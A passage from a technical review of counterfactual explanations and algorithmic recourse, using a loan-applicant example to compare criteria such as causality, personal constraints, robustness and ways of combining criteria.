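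For the loan applicant, a wait of three years works under both graphs, so the stricter method returns the wait that C requires. Not knowing the causal direction adds 0.6 years. If the two graphs have equal weight and the required share is one half, the other method returns 2.4 years, which fails if the bank has the wrong graph.

In a simulation by Li and colleagues, the looser requirement returned more actions, but fewer of them worked. The simulation had 1,000 cases with 20 features in a chain, for which 20 graphs were possible. The stricter method returned an action for 341 cases, and 251 of those actions worked under the true model. Requiring success under only 80% of the graphs raised the number of returned actions to 436, but only 184 worked. An action could now fail under up to four graphs, including the true one. All 436 actions had passed a second check against the fitted models,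 so that check did not detect the problem.

The effect of the uncertainty depends on what people can change. In a partly simulated loan problem with four possible graphs, the stricter method found an action for 94% of applicants when they could change their savings directly, and nearly all of those actions worked. When applicants could change only their education, income or loan amount, it found an action for 20%. Applicants with more options are more likely to have one that avoids the disputed influence.

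These experiments assume that the true graph is among the candidates and that no hidden factor affects several features. A bank could not confirm either assumption from its records alone.

### What the recipient knows

An explanation can describe something a person is able to do and still mean little to her. Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, imagine a patient at risk of diabetes. He may not understand advice to lower his blood sugar by 0.5 grams per litre, but he would understand advice to run 30 minutes longer and lose two kilograms. Their method, KICE (Knowledge Integration in Counterfactual Explanation), discourages changes to unfamiliar features:

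cost(e) = Σ (xᵢ − eᵢ)² over all features + λ · Σ (xᵢ − eᵢ)² over features not in E

E is the set of features the user knows about. With λ = 0, the method returns the nearest counterfactual. As λ grows, the method increasingly favours changes to the features in E.

Suppose the loan applicant expects a bank to consider her income and debt but doesn't know that it also considers her years in the job. In the original units, the nearest approved profile is (40.67, 19.33, 4.67), which mostly changes the feature she doesn't know about. With λ = 15, the formula gives (44, 16, 3), so her income rises by 4, her debt falls by 4 and she stays one more year. A larger λ would reduce the extra time in the job further but never eliminate it, because the squared penalty for a very small change is close to zero. The explanation could therefore still include her years in the job, even if the change were only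 a week.

Jeyasothy and colleagues chose a penalty over a strict rule because changing only the known features does not always produce a counterfactual. When they allowed changes only to features in E, 20% of the test cases in an artificial dataset and 11% in a breast cancer dataset had no counterfactual. Every test case in a dataset of Boston house prices had one.

For the remaining breast cancer cases, the average squared distance was 8.82 for the nearest counterfactual, 22.42 when only known features changed, and 10.74 with KICE. Compared with the nearest counterfactual, KICE reduced the squared change in unknown features by 83%, from 7.27 to 1.25, but increased the squared distance by 22%.

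That looks like a good trade-off, but no users took part. The researchers trained a shallow decision tree on the data and treated the features in it as the user's knowledge. They also chose λ separately for each dataset "to observe interesting results". The experiment shows that the formula shifts changes towards a chosen set of features, but it did not test whether anyone finds the resulting explanations easier to understand.

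They also recognise that some people would want the opposite, an explanation that adds to what they already know. A method would provide this by penalising changes to familiar features. The most valuable thing the bank tells the loan applicant could be that her years in the job count at all, and a large λ would make this less prominent in the explanation.

### What she can't do, and what she finds hard

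Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, separate two kinds of personal limit. A hard constraint removes a feature from the search because this person can't change it, even if most people can. A soft constraint expresses how difficult she finds each remaining change, through a weight in the cost:

costᵤ(a; x) = Σ wᵤ,ᵢ · cost(aᵢ), over the features that user u can change

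In the loan example, the MAD-weighted distances can serve as the basic costs. Suppose the applicant can't raise her income and finds repaying debt twice as hard as those distances imply.

| What the method takes into account | A | B | C | D | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither limit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | A |
| She can't raise her income | excluded | 2 | 3 | excluded | B |
| Debt is twice as hard | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | A |
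| Both limits | excluded | 4 | 3 | excluded | C |

The right answer for her is C, which ranks last of the four before the method considers her limits. If the bank asks about only one of those limits, the method gives the wrong result. She also needs to be able to rule out a raise completely. If the bank's form only let her rate a raise as twice as hard, A would have the lowest score, 2, and the bank would recommend it over C at 3 and B at 4.

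Earlier work on personalisation mostly concerned soft constraints. Yadav and colleagues (2021) address uncertainty about a person's costs. Suppose the bank knows that the applicant can't raise her income but doesn't know how hard she finds repaying debt. If half of such applicants find repayment as hard as the MADs imply and the other half find it twice as hard, B has an expected cost of (2 + 4)/2 = 3, the same as C. Showing her both B and C and letting her choose lowers the expected cost to (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5.

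In *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, De Toni and colleagues ask the user for her preferences by showing her candidate recommendations. Each choice she makes narrows down the weights, which improves the next recommendations. If an applicant prefers C, with a basic cost of 3, to A, with a basic cost of 1, then she must find a raise, relative to waiting, at least three times as hard as the MADs imply.

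Budde and colleagues object that the first recommendations in such a process may include things the person can't do, and that several rounds of questions are tiring and reveal more about her. They prefer to ask before the search begins, and describe three ways of doing so:

- The person sorts the features into those she can change and those she can't.
- She also ranks the changeable ones by difficulty.
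- She gives each changeable feature a difficulty score, as on a survey scale, and marks the others as impossible.

They turn a rank or score s into a weight. Their formula simplifies to

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) · ((s − 1)/(s_max − 1))^α

Here s_max is the worst score among the features this person can change, and α sets how the weight rises with the score. With α = 1, the weight rises evenly from one score to the next. With a larger α, more of the increase occurs near the difficult end, and with a smaller α, more occurs near the easy end.

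A ranking is easy to give, but it leaves the designer many settings to choose. Suppose the applicant rules out a raise and ranks waiting as easier than repaying debt. If w_min is 1, C scores 3 and B scores 2 × w_max, whatever α is. The method picks the option with the lower score, which is B if w_max is below 1.5 and C if it is above. Her ranking doesn't determine w_max. Budde and colleagues tune such settings to work well across a population, and the resulting values may not suit her.

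### How personal limits affected the results

Budde and colleagues tested how such limits affect recommendations. Their main dataset consists of simulated loan applicants with seven features, four of which can in principle be changed: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. The second dataset, Give Me Some Credit, contains real applicants, but they had to assume a causal graph. They had no data on real preferences for either dataset, so they drew each person's limits and rankings at random.

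The experiment compared two ways of finding an action, a grid search and iCARMA. The grid search used the simulation's true causal equations and accepted only plausible results. iCARMA trains one neural network to choose which features to change and another to choose by how much, and it learns approximate causal equations from the data and a graph. It is much faster, but it treats plausibility as a penalty term rather than a requirement. Validity is the share of people whose recommended action gets them approved, and plausibility is the share whose new profile is at least as likely as their old one.

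| Features each person can change | Validity, grid search | Validity, iCARMA | Plausibility, iCARMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

The grid search had perfect plausibility by design, but this reduced its validity. iCARMA kept finding actions that worked, but more and more of them led to unusual profiles. On Give Me Some Credit, random hard constraints reduced iCARMA's validity from 88.0% to 75.3% and its plausibility from 95.6% to 88.6%.

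Most people with one changeable feature do have a way to get approved, despite the fall to 22%. When the researchers dropped the plausibility requirement, the grid search succeeded for 87.6% of them, and for 99.4% of people with two changeable features. The requirement is strict because it compares each person's new profile with her old one. An applicant with a very typical profile can make few changes that meet it, even if many approved people resemble the profile she would reach.

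Average costs rose only slightly as the number of changeable features fell. For the grid search, the average went from 0.057 with four features to 0.077 with one. But these averages exclude people for whom the search found no working recommendation, and those people may well have needed the largest changes. Without the plausibility requirement, far more people got a recommendation, and the average with one changeable feature was 0.135.

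Soft constraints reduced validity less. When people ranked all four features, both methods succeeded about as often as before. When iCARMA ignored the rankings, its recommendations included the person's least preferred feature for 85.2% of people, and with evenly rising weights this fell to 2.9%. For the grid search, the share fell only from 61.4% to 44.3%, probably because the plausibility requirement left it fewer alternatives.

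Budde and colleagues conclude that preferences involve milder trade-offs than hard limits. This holds for validity but not for iCARMA's plausibility, which fell from 88.6% to 53.2% with the rankings, below the 60.0% it achieved with randomly drawn hard limits. Results were similar with difficulty scores, although the shape of the weights mattered more than it did with rankings. Plausibility was 71.3% when the weights rose mostly at the easy end and 50.0% when they rose mostly at the difficult end.

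When people ruled out some features and ranked the rest, iCARMA recommended that 44.0% of them change the remaining feature they least preferred. Some of these recommendations are unavoidable, because a person who can change only one feature has no alternative.

Personal limits can also make recourse less equal. In another experiment on the simulated loans, everyone could change two features. A "privileged" group was more likely to be able to change income and savings, and everyone else the loan's amount and duration. Budde and colleagues assigned people to the privileged group at random, by income (the top 25%), or by an invented race attribute (90% of white applicants and 5% of the others).

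In a simulation by Budde and colleagues, women faced higher costs and less plausible recommendations than men even when everyone could change all four features. The gap grew when limits on these changes were assigned at random, and grew more when the limits depended on income. When the limits depended on race, gaps appeared between racial groups, although race affected nothing else in the simulation. Non-white women were worst off. The paper plots these differences but doesn't give numerical values for them.

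The researchers built the unequal limits into the simulation, so the results can't show how large such gaps are among real borrowers. But an audit could miss these gaps, since a bank that assumed everyone could change the same four features would have found no racial difference.

### Who supplies the information

When Laugel and colleagues describe user-context criteria, they assume that information about the user is available, for instance because she has listed the features she can change. In the published experiments, someone other than the user usually supplies this information.

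Ustun and colleagues themselves decided that credit card customers could change their spending, payments and education. For another dataset, they assumed that everyone could change every feature except age and number of dependants. One of the resulting lists of changes, for a 28-year-old, includes raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. An applicant would not suggest paying late as a way to get a loan, and a lender should not recommend it.

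A designer can reasonably set some limits for everybody, such as those on age. Income is different because a raise may be realistic for one applicant but not for another with an identical file. Budde and colleagues argue that ignoring such differences can leave people blamed for not following advice they never had the means to follow.

Asking each person about her limits risks dishonest answers. Budde and colleagues assume that people will answer honestly, since an applicant who misstates her limits gets advice that suits her less well. This is convincing if she gets only advice. But they also suggest that governments or other third parties could help people who have no workable option, and then an applicant might gain by exaggerating her limits.

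The form of the question also matters. Budde and colleagues cite a study by Koh and colleagues (2024) in which participants benefited more from ruling out features or setting acceptable ranges than from assigning priorities. Setting these limits reduced frustration, and assigning priorities made the task feel more demanding. The loan applicant can probably say more easily that she can't get a raise than whether repaying debt is 1.4 or 1.6 times as hard as waiting.

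A causal model usually comes from researchers or data and describes a whole population. But the applicant may know something about her own case that can't be determined from the records. If her contract guarantees a raise of 1 for every further year, the bank no longer has to guess whether staying in the job increases her income, and can tell her to come back in 2.4 years instead of three.

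## Where do the taxonomies disagree?

The surveys disagree about what to call a criterion, which category to put it in and which criteria to cover. Differences in names cause a lot of confusion but are the easiest to resolve, because a reader can compare the formulas. Which category a criterion is in matters more, since it can affect where a bank, for example, looks for information. The most serious disagreement is about which criteria to cover. Most lists leave out the possibility that a counterfactual may stop working before the person has finished acting on it.

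### One word, several meanings

The taxonomies disagree most about the meaning of "feasibility". Guidotti gives it as another name for both plausibility and actionability. Karimi and colleagues use it for actionability, while Verma and colleagues use it for a metric of whether a counterfactual satisfies the causal relations between features.

The loan example shows how much these meanings differ. Suppose the three approved applicants' values set the plausible range for each feature. The applicant's pay rises by 1 with each additional year in her job, but she can't negotiate any other raise.

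| Meaning of "feasible" | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value is within the range of the approved applicants | no | no | no | yes |
| She can make the change | no | yes | yes | no |
| The profile respects the link between years and pay | yes | yes | no | yes |

C fails the causal test because it leaves her income at 40 after three more years. No candidate passes all three tests. If the bank promised her "feasible" explanations, she might see only D, or B and C, or everything except C, depending on which survey the developers followed.

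"Proximity" is almost as ambiguous. Verma and colleagues and Guidotti use it to mean nearness to the instance, while Laugel and colleagues use it to mean nearness to real cases. In the original units, C is the closest of the four candidates to the applicant and the furthest from the approved cases, so it ranks best under the first definition and worst under the second.

This table translates between the four surveys.

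| Idea | Verma and colleagues, 2020 | Karimi and colleagues | Guidotti | Laugel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small distance from the instance | proximity | low dissimilarity | similarity, proximity | closeness |
| Few changed features | sparsity | sparsity | minimality, sparsity | sparsity |
| Agreement with known cases | data manifold closeness | plausibility | plausibility, feasibility, reliability | density, proximity, justification |
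| Only changes the person can make | actionability, feature preference | actionability, feasibility | actionability, feasibility | actionability |
| Respect for causal links | causality, feasibility | part of computing a recommendation | causality | causality |
| The desired prediction | validity | model constraint | validity | search space |
| Several different answers | diversity | diversity | diversity | diversity, outside the three groups |
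| Similar answers for similar people | not listed | robustness | stability, robustness | not listed |

The surveys also differ on how counterfactual explanations relate to contrastive ones. Guidotti sees no practical difference. Karimi and colleagues start from Miller's review of social science research. He concluded that people who ask "Why P?" usually mean "Why P rather than Q?", with Q left unsaid. For example, an applicant who asks why the bank refused her presumably expected it to approve her. For Karimi and colleagues, a contrastive explanation describes a profile that the bank would have approved, and a consequential recommendation describes the actions that would have led to that profile. They call both counterfactual because each imagines a change in the events behind the decision.

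Verma and colleagues use "contrastive" more broadly. Their contrastive explanations include pertinent positives, which are features whose values are enough to produce the decision. If nobody who applies to the bank earns more than 50, the applicant's debt of 20 and two years in the job guarantee a refusal, because even an income of 50 would give only 50 − 20 + 8 = 38. This is a good explanation of the refusal, but it isn't a counterfactual, because it describes no alternative profile. Before treating the two terms as synonyms, it is therefore worth checking whether a "contrastive" method returns pertinent positives.

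### Where causality belongs

Laugel and colleagues put causality among the user-context criteria. They treat causal constraints as one way to make explanations actionable, reasoning that a person can act on an explanation only if it accounts for how features affect one another. Guidotti lists causality as a separate property but ties it to plausibility, since he considers a counterfactual entirely plausible only if it respects causal relationships. Karimi and colleagues use causal knowledge to distinguish explanations from recommendations.

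One objection to the first view is that a causal graph describes the world, not the user. Guidotti's examples support this objection. A longer lease may change the periodic tax on it, and a longer loan usually has a higher interest rate. Governments and lenders set those links, which are the same for every applicant. Karimi and colleagues call the causal graph "a model of nature itself" and say that the actions open to someone depend on her circumstances, which the causal model does not determine. Two applicants with identical files might therefore have different actions open to them under the same graph.

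Some causal information comes from the user. People who share a graph can still have different equations, so the bank may have to ask an applicant, for example, whether her contract guarantees a yearly raise. Laugel and colleagues could make this point in reply, and could add that the graph matters only because somebody wants to act. Both points are fair, but neither shows that all causal information comes from the user.

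Guidotti's link between causality and plausibility is harder to defend. Suppose the bank's records contain many people at (40, 20, 5), all of whom started on lower pay than the applicant. That profile is plausible by any measure of density, but the applicant wouldn't reach it by waiting, because after three years she would earn 43. Density depends on who is in the records, so it can't establish how this applicant's own profile would change, which is what causality requires.

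Karimi and colleagues justify the distinction between explanations and recommendations by what each requires. An explanation needs only the relationship between the model's inputs and its prediction, while a recommendation also needs the relationships among the inputs. The model computes a score from whatever numbers it receives, so the bank's model would approve (40, 20, 5) even if nobody could wait three years without a raise. A developer checking the model would want to know that, but a causal constraint would hide it.

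Explanations also usually minimise a distance that is the same in both directions, while the effort that a recommendation minimises can depend on the direction of the change. Karimi and colleagues point out that it is easier to spend $500 than to save it.

Their distinction is less sharp in practice, because some methods for finding counterfactuals include causality in the penalty. Laugel and colleagues cite the method by Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, which trades the l1 distance against how well a counterfactual satisfies causal constraints. Causality is a criterion like any other in that method, and a developer can give it more or less weight. According to Verma and colleagues, the method can work with only part of a causal graph.

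Karimi and colleagues still give the best account of when causality matters. But a table of the information each criterion needs should list causal knowledge separately from the instance (x), the data (X) and the user (U). A bank that classes causal knowledge as user information will ask the applicant, who may know her own contract but not how changing jobs usually affects pay. If the bank instead treats it as a form of plausibility, it will search its records, which can't establish which of two variables influences the other.

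### Are plausibility and actionability distinct?

The dispute over causality also affects the visa example that Karimi and colleagues use to distinguish plausibility from actionability. In that example, a different birthplace is plausible for the student who was refused a visa, but not actionable.

This example works if "plausible" means that people with such a profile exist. But birthplace also influences a person's schooling, languages and much else, and a counterfactual that changes only the birthplace ignores those influences. It is therefore not entirely plausible by Guidotti's stricter standard. Someone who accepts that standard could say that the counterfactual fails both criteria, in which case the example doesn't distinguish between them.

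The loan example shows the difference between plausibility and actionability. Under a pay freeze, the applicant can reach C, which resembles none of the approved applicants, but not D, which closely resembles one and breaks no causal link. Plausibility depends on how the resulting profile compares with other people's profiles, while actionability depends on whether she can get there from her present one.

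Keeping the two criteria separate is useful because a method that merges them into one "feasibility" score can't show which one a counterfactual failed. A counterfactual that changes only the student's birthplace is useless to the student as advice, but it could reveal bias. Guidotti makes this point about non-actionable features in general.

### Limits that apply to everyone

Laugel and colleagues describe actionability in terms of a list of editable features that the user provides. Verma and colleagues start instead from features nobody can change, such as race and country of origin, and say a recommended counterfactual should never alter them. The bank can apply such a list without knowing anything about the applicant. Some limits, such as the rule that age can't go down, need even less information, because a method can check them just by comparing e with x.

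Under the test that Laugel and colleagues apply, this global form of actionability has more in common with closeness and sparsity than with personalisation, because only individual limits require information about the user (U).

Someone still has to list the features that may change. Guidotti says that this choice depends on the "seller" of the explainer and on whether people already know that the decision system is fair. It also depends on who is acting. Karimi and colleagues point out that political activists may together change a law that no individual could. A list of features also can't express every limit. In Guidotti's example, circumstances rule out living in a particular place while holding a particular job. He knew of no method in his survey that considered such cases.

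### Validity and diversity

Laugel and colleagues build validity into the search space, so the only candidates are instances with a different prediction. Guidotti also includes a different prediction in his definition of a counterfactual, but then lists validity as a property and records which methods guarantee it. Verma and colleagues score validity as the share of a method's outputs that get the desired prediction.

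These positions are compatible if "validity" can describe either a counterfactual or a method. An altered profile that gets the same prediction isn't a counterfactual, but a method can still return one by mistake. The choice still affects comparisons between methods. Suppose one method returns an answer for each of 100 applicants, and 80 of them change the prediction. Another returns answers for only 80 applicants, and all of them change the prediction. Both methods find counterfactuals for 80 people, but the first has a validity of 80% and the second 100%. A benchmark should therefore also report coverage, which Karimi and colleagues define as the number of people for whom a method finds a plausible counterfactual when at least one exists.

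The surveys classify diversity differently. Guidotti lists it among the properties of counterfactuals, although it describes a set of them. Karimi and colleagues treat it as an extra constraint, which developers often add because they don't know a user's preferences. Laugel and colleagues discuss it separately from their three groups, for much the same reason. Separating it seems right, because a method can calculate how much several counterfactuals differ without information about U, but it usually needs several only because it lacks that information. Amgoud and Cooper list diversity with stability as a property of sets of explanations. The disagreement matters little, because the surveys all define diversity for several counterfactuals together.

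### Robustness as a missing category

Verma and colleagues state the assumption behind most counterfactual advice, that the classifier will be the same when the applicant applies again. Laugel and colleagues mention robustness to manipulation but leave it outside the scope of their review. Jiang and colleagues surveyed the research on robustness, with a table covering 35 methods, and found that it dealt with four separate forms.

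| Form of robustness | What may change | What should stay the same | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model changes | the parameters of the model, usually through retraining | the counterfactual is still valid | 18 |
| Model multiplicity | which of several similarly accurate models applies | the counterfactual is still valid | 3 |
| Noisy execution | the person's final profile, which slightly misses the target | the new profile is still valid | 9 |
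| Input changes | the instance, which is replaced by a similar one | the two counterfactuals are similar | 5 |

For a counterfactual e and a classifier f, robustness to model changes requires f′(e) = f(e) for every slightly changed version f′ of f. Robustness to noisy execution requires f(e + σ) = f(e) for every small error σ the person makes in carrying out the recommended change.

All four loan candidates score exactly 40, so none leaves a margin for error. If the applicant aims for A but her raise falls 100 short, her score is 39.9 and the bank refuses her. She could instead aim for a score of 41, with either an income of 53 or a debt of 7. She could then miss either target by 1,000 and still be approved.

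The two plans are not equally robust to retraining. Suppose the new model multiplies debt by 1.1 instead of 1. The profile (53, 20, 2) falls to 53 − 22 + 8 = 39, which is too low, while (40, 7, 2) scores 40 − 7.7 + 8 = 40.3 and still passes. Jiang and colleagues cite a finding by Maragno and colleagues that these two forms of robustness are independent in general, even for linear models, so a safety margin against one kind of error need not protect against the other.

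For model multiplicity, suppose the bank could equally well have chosen this model:

score = income − 1.5 × debt + 4 × years, with approval at 32 or more

It makes the same decisions as the original model for the applicant, the three approved people and the refused one at (44, 17, 2). But it gives A and C only 30 points each, while B gets 36 and D gets 33, so only B and D still work if the bank switches models.

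Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measured the size of this problem on German credit data with 24 linear models. The experiment used people whom at least half of the models rejected, and limited how far each person could move, measured as straight-line distance on scaled features. With a limit of 2, 92.5% of people on average had an action that worked for a given model, 64.4% had a working action for every model, though not necessarily the same one, and 57.2% had a single action that worked for all 24. When the limit was 5, Jabbari's method found a common action for 99.7% of people.

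The recommended actions worked much less reliably on models that the method had not used. In a test with 12 neural networks on the same data and a limit of 3, the recommended action worked on all 12 for 94% of people. When Jabbari tried the same actions on 50 further networks, they worked on all 50 for only 20% of people. Some of that drop is due to the larger number of networks, but a claim that a counterfactual is robust still means little unless it specifies which models it covers.

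Unlike the other changes, input changes can be a problem even when every counterfactual works. Suppose a method minimises the l1 distance in the original units, may change only one feature and cannot suggest waiting more than three years. It tells the loan applicant to wait three years. A second applicant with an income of 39.9 and an otherwise identical file is 12.1 points short, and three years would give her only 12, so the method tells her to earn 12,100 more or repay that amount. Both answers are correct, but the two women could reasonably ask why such similar files led to such different advice. Guidotti's stability covers only this one of the four forms of robustness.

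Plausibility helps make a counterfactual robust, but it is not a substitute for testing the counterfactual on other models. Jiang and colleagues cite theoretical results by Pawelczyk and colleagues showing that counterfactuals near the data are more likely to stay valid under other models than those closest to the original instance. In experiments, however, the validity of plausible counterfactuals under other models was still much lower than 100%, and they required larger changes to the instance.

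It would be better to add a set of classifiers, F, to the table of x, X and U. Validity means that the current classifier gives the desired prediction, and robustness to retraining or to rival models means that every classifier in F does. Checking robustness to noisy execution also requires an estimate of the likely errors. The user could provide some of this estimate, since a salaried employee can usually predict her income better than a freelancer can. Robustness to input changes is a property of the method, because checking it requires running the method on several similar instances.

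For recourse, omitting robustness to retraining matters more than any dispute over names, since even a counterfactual that is close, sparse, plausible and actionable may fail once the model is retrained. An applicant who only wants to contest last month's refusal doesn't need this robustness, because retraining doesn't change the model that made that decision.

### Could axioms replace the lists?

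Amgoud and Cooper avoid some of these ambiguities by starting from nine formal axioms. In their framework, an explainer takes a classifier and an instance and returns a set of explanations. Each explanation is a list of feature values, such as "debt = 8", and each feature has a finite number of possible values.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | there is always at least one explanation |
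| Non-Triviality | no explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | all instances in the same class get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | an explanation contains only values that the instance has |
| Coreness | an explanation contains only values that every instance in the class has |
| Sceptical Validity | changing exactly these values always changes the class, whatever the new values are |
| Novelty | an explanation contains no value that the instance has |
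| Strong Validity | no instance with these values is in the original class |
| Weak Validity | giving the instance these values changes its class |

"Feasibility" here has yet another meaning. A feasible explanation names something that is already true of the applicant, such as her debt of 20.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations of axioms are impossible. One is Success, Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty. Success requires the explainer to return at least one explanation, and Non-Triviality requires that explanation to contain at least one value. Feasibility requires the instance to have that value, but Novelty requires the instance not to have it.

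Any three of these four axioms are compatible. Without Feasibility, for example, the explainer can return ordinary counterfactuals such as "debt = 8", and without Novelty it can return the applicant's own values. The theorem therefore formalises the idea that a single list of values can show either what led to the refusal or what would have avoided it, but not both.

The axioms lead to five types of counterfactual. To see them in the loan example, suppose income can be 40, 46 or 52, debt can be 8, 14 or 20, and years in the job can be 2 or 5. Of the 18 possible profiles, the bank refuses only (40, 20, 2), (46, 20, 2) and (40, 14, 2).

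| Type | Meaning | Example for the applicant at (40, 20, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | the bank refuses nobody who lacks these values | two years in the job |
| Sceptical necessary reason | if all these values change, and nothing else does, the bank approves her | an income of 40 and a debt of 20 |
| Global sufficient reason | the bank approves everyone with these values | five years in the job and a debt of 20 |
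| Sceptical sufficient reason | the bank approves everyone with these values, and she has none of them | a debt of 8 |
| Credulous sufficient reason | the bank would approve her if she had these new values | an income of 46 and a debt of 14 |

The second row works because the bank approves all four profiles that change both her income and her debt while leaving her years at two. The example in the last row is also a sceptical sufficient reason, since the bank approves everyone with that income and debt. But for someone at (46, 20, 2), a debt of 14 is a credulous sufficient reason, because it would get that person the loan, and not a sceptical one, because the bank refuses (40, 14, 2), which has the same debt.

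Amgoud and Cooper suggest that necessary reasons, where they exist, suit people better than sufficient ones, because one short statement covers many possible changes. But they may rarely exist for numerical features, since a necessary reason has to hold for every alternative value, including worse ones. In the original loan example, the applicant has no necessary reason, because the bank would still refuse her with an income of 39, a debt of 21, one year in the job or any combination of these. Even in the small version, adding 30 as a possible debt removes the global necessary reason, because the bank would refuse an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 30 and five years in the job.

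The framework can't replace the lists of criteria, because it gives no way to choose between candidates of the same type. A, B, C and D, for example, are all credulous sufficient reasons. Amgoud and Cooper prove that an explainer satisfies Success, Novelty and Weak Validity exactly when it ranks all possible lists of values, puts those that work above those that don't, and returns the highest-ranked ones. The framework doesn't provide this ranking, but closeness, sparsity and the other familiar criteria can. Amgoud and Cooper describe such properties as a complement to their classification. They also warn that requiring actionable features may violate Success, since some people may have no permitted change that works.

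The nine axioms refer only to the classifier, the possible feature values and the instance. They don't use other people's records or information about the user, so they can't express density or personal limits. They do make clear what kind of statement an explainer returns. The surveys had little reason to record this because nearly all existing methods return credulous sufficient reasons. A column for it in Guidotti's table would have had almost the same entry in every row. The column would become useful if developers built methods for the three types that Amgoud and Cooper identify as new: sceptical necessary reasons, global sufficient reasons and sceptical sufficient reasons.

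## What happens when criteria of different kinds are combined?

When criteria favour different counterfactuals, a method needs a rule for choosing between them, called an aggregation. Laugel and colleagues observe that developers discuss their criteria at length but rarely justify how they combine them.

The loan example shows how much depends on this rule. It combines one instance-only criterion, the distance from the applicant, with one data-context criterion, the distance to the nearest approved case. Both distances use the MADs as before, and smaller values are better.

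| Candidate | What differs | Distance from the applicant | Distance to the nearest approved case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | income up by 12 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| B | debt down by 12 | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| C | three more years in the job | 3.00 | 4.17 |
| D | income up by 6, debt down by 6 | 1.50 | 0.08 |

Counterfactual A is the closest and D is the most plausible, so the two criteria give different results. This conflict isn't inevitable, unlike the one between the axioms that Amgoud and Cooper proved incompatible. If the bank had once approved someone at (52, 20, 2), A would be both the closest and the most plausible.

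### Weighted sums

A weighted sum turns the two criteria into one number:

distance from the applicant + λ · distance to the nearest approved case

A's total is 1 + 1.42λ and D's is 1.5 + 0.08λ. The totals are equal at λ = 0.375, so the method picks A below that value and D above it. It never picks B or C, because D is better than either of them on both criteria.

The weight sets the rate at which the method trades one criterion for the other. With λ = 0.375, the method accepts 0.375 more distance from the applicant for each unit it gains in nearness to an approved case. The rate is the same everywhere, and a good enough score on one criterion can make up for any score on the other. But the rate is hard to choose, because one distance measures how much the applicant must change and the other measures how closely she would resemble approved customers. Laugel and colleagues point out that criteria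 often have no common unit.

The right weight also depends on the formula. Suppose the bank replaces the distance to the nearest approved case with the average distance to all three. A then scores 3.86 and D scores 2.75, and the value of λ at which the choice switches from A to D rises from 0.375 to 0.45. A developer who left λ at 0.4 would get D with the first formula and A with the second.

Weighted sums can also miss reasonable compromises. A fifth candidate, E, has an income of 50, a debt of 17 and two years in the job. Its score of 41 leaves a small margin for error, and its distances of 1.33 and 0.75 put it between A and D on both criteria. Yet E never has the lowest total, whatever the value of λ. It comes closest at λ = 0.375, where its total is 1.61 and A and D each total 1.53.

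Laugel and colleagues worry more about compromises that satisfy each criterion only partly. For example, someone who receives a counterfactual from Mahajan, Tan and Sharma's method may not realise that it can break a causal link in order to shorten the distance.

### Orders of priority

Many methods avoid weighing criteria against each other by putting one first. They usually turn it into a constraint and optimise the other criterion among the candidates that satisfy it. Artelt and Hammer look for the closest counterfactual in a region where the data is dense enough, and Ustun and colleagues look for the permitted action that minimises a cost function. Growing Spheres puts closeness first and reduces the number of changed features afterwards. Putting one criterion first can also make the search easier, because a method can prepare the permitted region in advance, as FACE does when it builds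 its graph.

This approach assumes that no gain in closeness can make up for failing the constraint. It also needs a threshold. If the bank requires a profile within 1 of an approved case, D and E qualify, and the method picks E because it is closer to the applicant. With a threshold of 0.5 it picks D, and with 1.5 it picks A. A threshold is probably easier to explain to an applicant than λ, but it can exclude a profile over a tiny difference in distance. With a threshold of 1.41, the bank would reject A for missing the limit by less than 0.01.

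Another version, the lexicographic approach, ranks the criteria without thresholds. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) uses it. In its strict form, the second criterion matters only when candidates tie on the first. Exact distances rarely tie, so in practice someone has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie.

### Pareto fronts

A method can also leave the choice open by returning the Pareto front, which is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In the loan example, the front consists of A, D and E. Finding it requires only knowing which direction is better on each criterion, so the criteria don't need a common unit.

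Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, applied this idea to counterfactuals. Their method, MOC, minimises four quantities separately: the gap between the prediction and the desired one, the distance from the instance, the number of changed features, and the distance to the nearest known case. It uses an evolutionary algorithm:

1. Start with a population of altered profiles, changing influential features more often than others.
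2. Combine and randomly alter these profiles, sometimes resetting a feature to its original value.
3. Sort the results into successive fronts. Within a front, prefer profiles that differ from the rest in their scores and in their feature values.
4. Repeat for a set number of generations.

According to *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes a software package containing MOC, the method returns every non-dominated profile from all generations.

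Dandl and colleagues tried MOC on a 22-year-old woman in the German credit data who wanted to borrow 5,951 over 48 months. The model gave her a 41% probability of being a good risk, and they aimed for at least 50%. MOC found 136 profiles, but only 82 reached the target. The other 54 could stay on the Pareto front because MOC treats the prediction as one objective among several, so a profile that changes little can be non-dominated even if the bank would still refuse the loan. The applicant's unaltered profile is always non-dominated, since no other profile is at distance zero from it. MOC can penalise profiles that miss the target, but a hard constraint would have removed them.

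All 82 valid profiles had a shorter loan, and 86% also had a different loan amount. An applicant could reasonably conclude that she should ask for a shorter loan, with more confidence than a single counterfactual would have given her.

The usefulness of a Pareto front depends on the formulas used to measure each criterion. *CountARFactuals* (2024) points out that MOC by default measures plausibility by the distance to the single nearest case, so a profile close to one unusual person can score well even if there are almost no other cases nearby. Dandl and colleagues also leave open how people should choose from the front.

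### The half-moons and Boston experiment

Laugel and colleagues tested how much the rule for combining criteria matters when the criteria stay the same. They used a support vector classifier on an artificial dataset shaped like two half-moons, and a random forest on the Boston house prices. For one randomly chosen instance in each dataset, they measured closeness by straight-line distance and density by a kernel estimate for the target class. They compared five rules: a weighted sum, the closest case that is dense enough, the densest case that is close enough, and each criterion alone.

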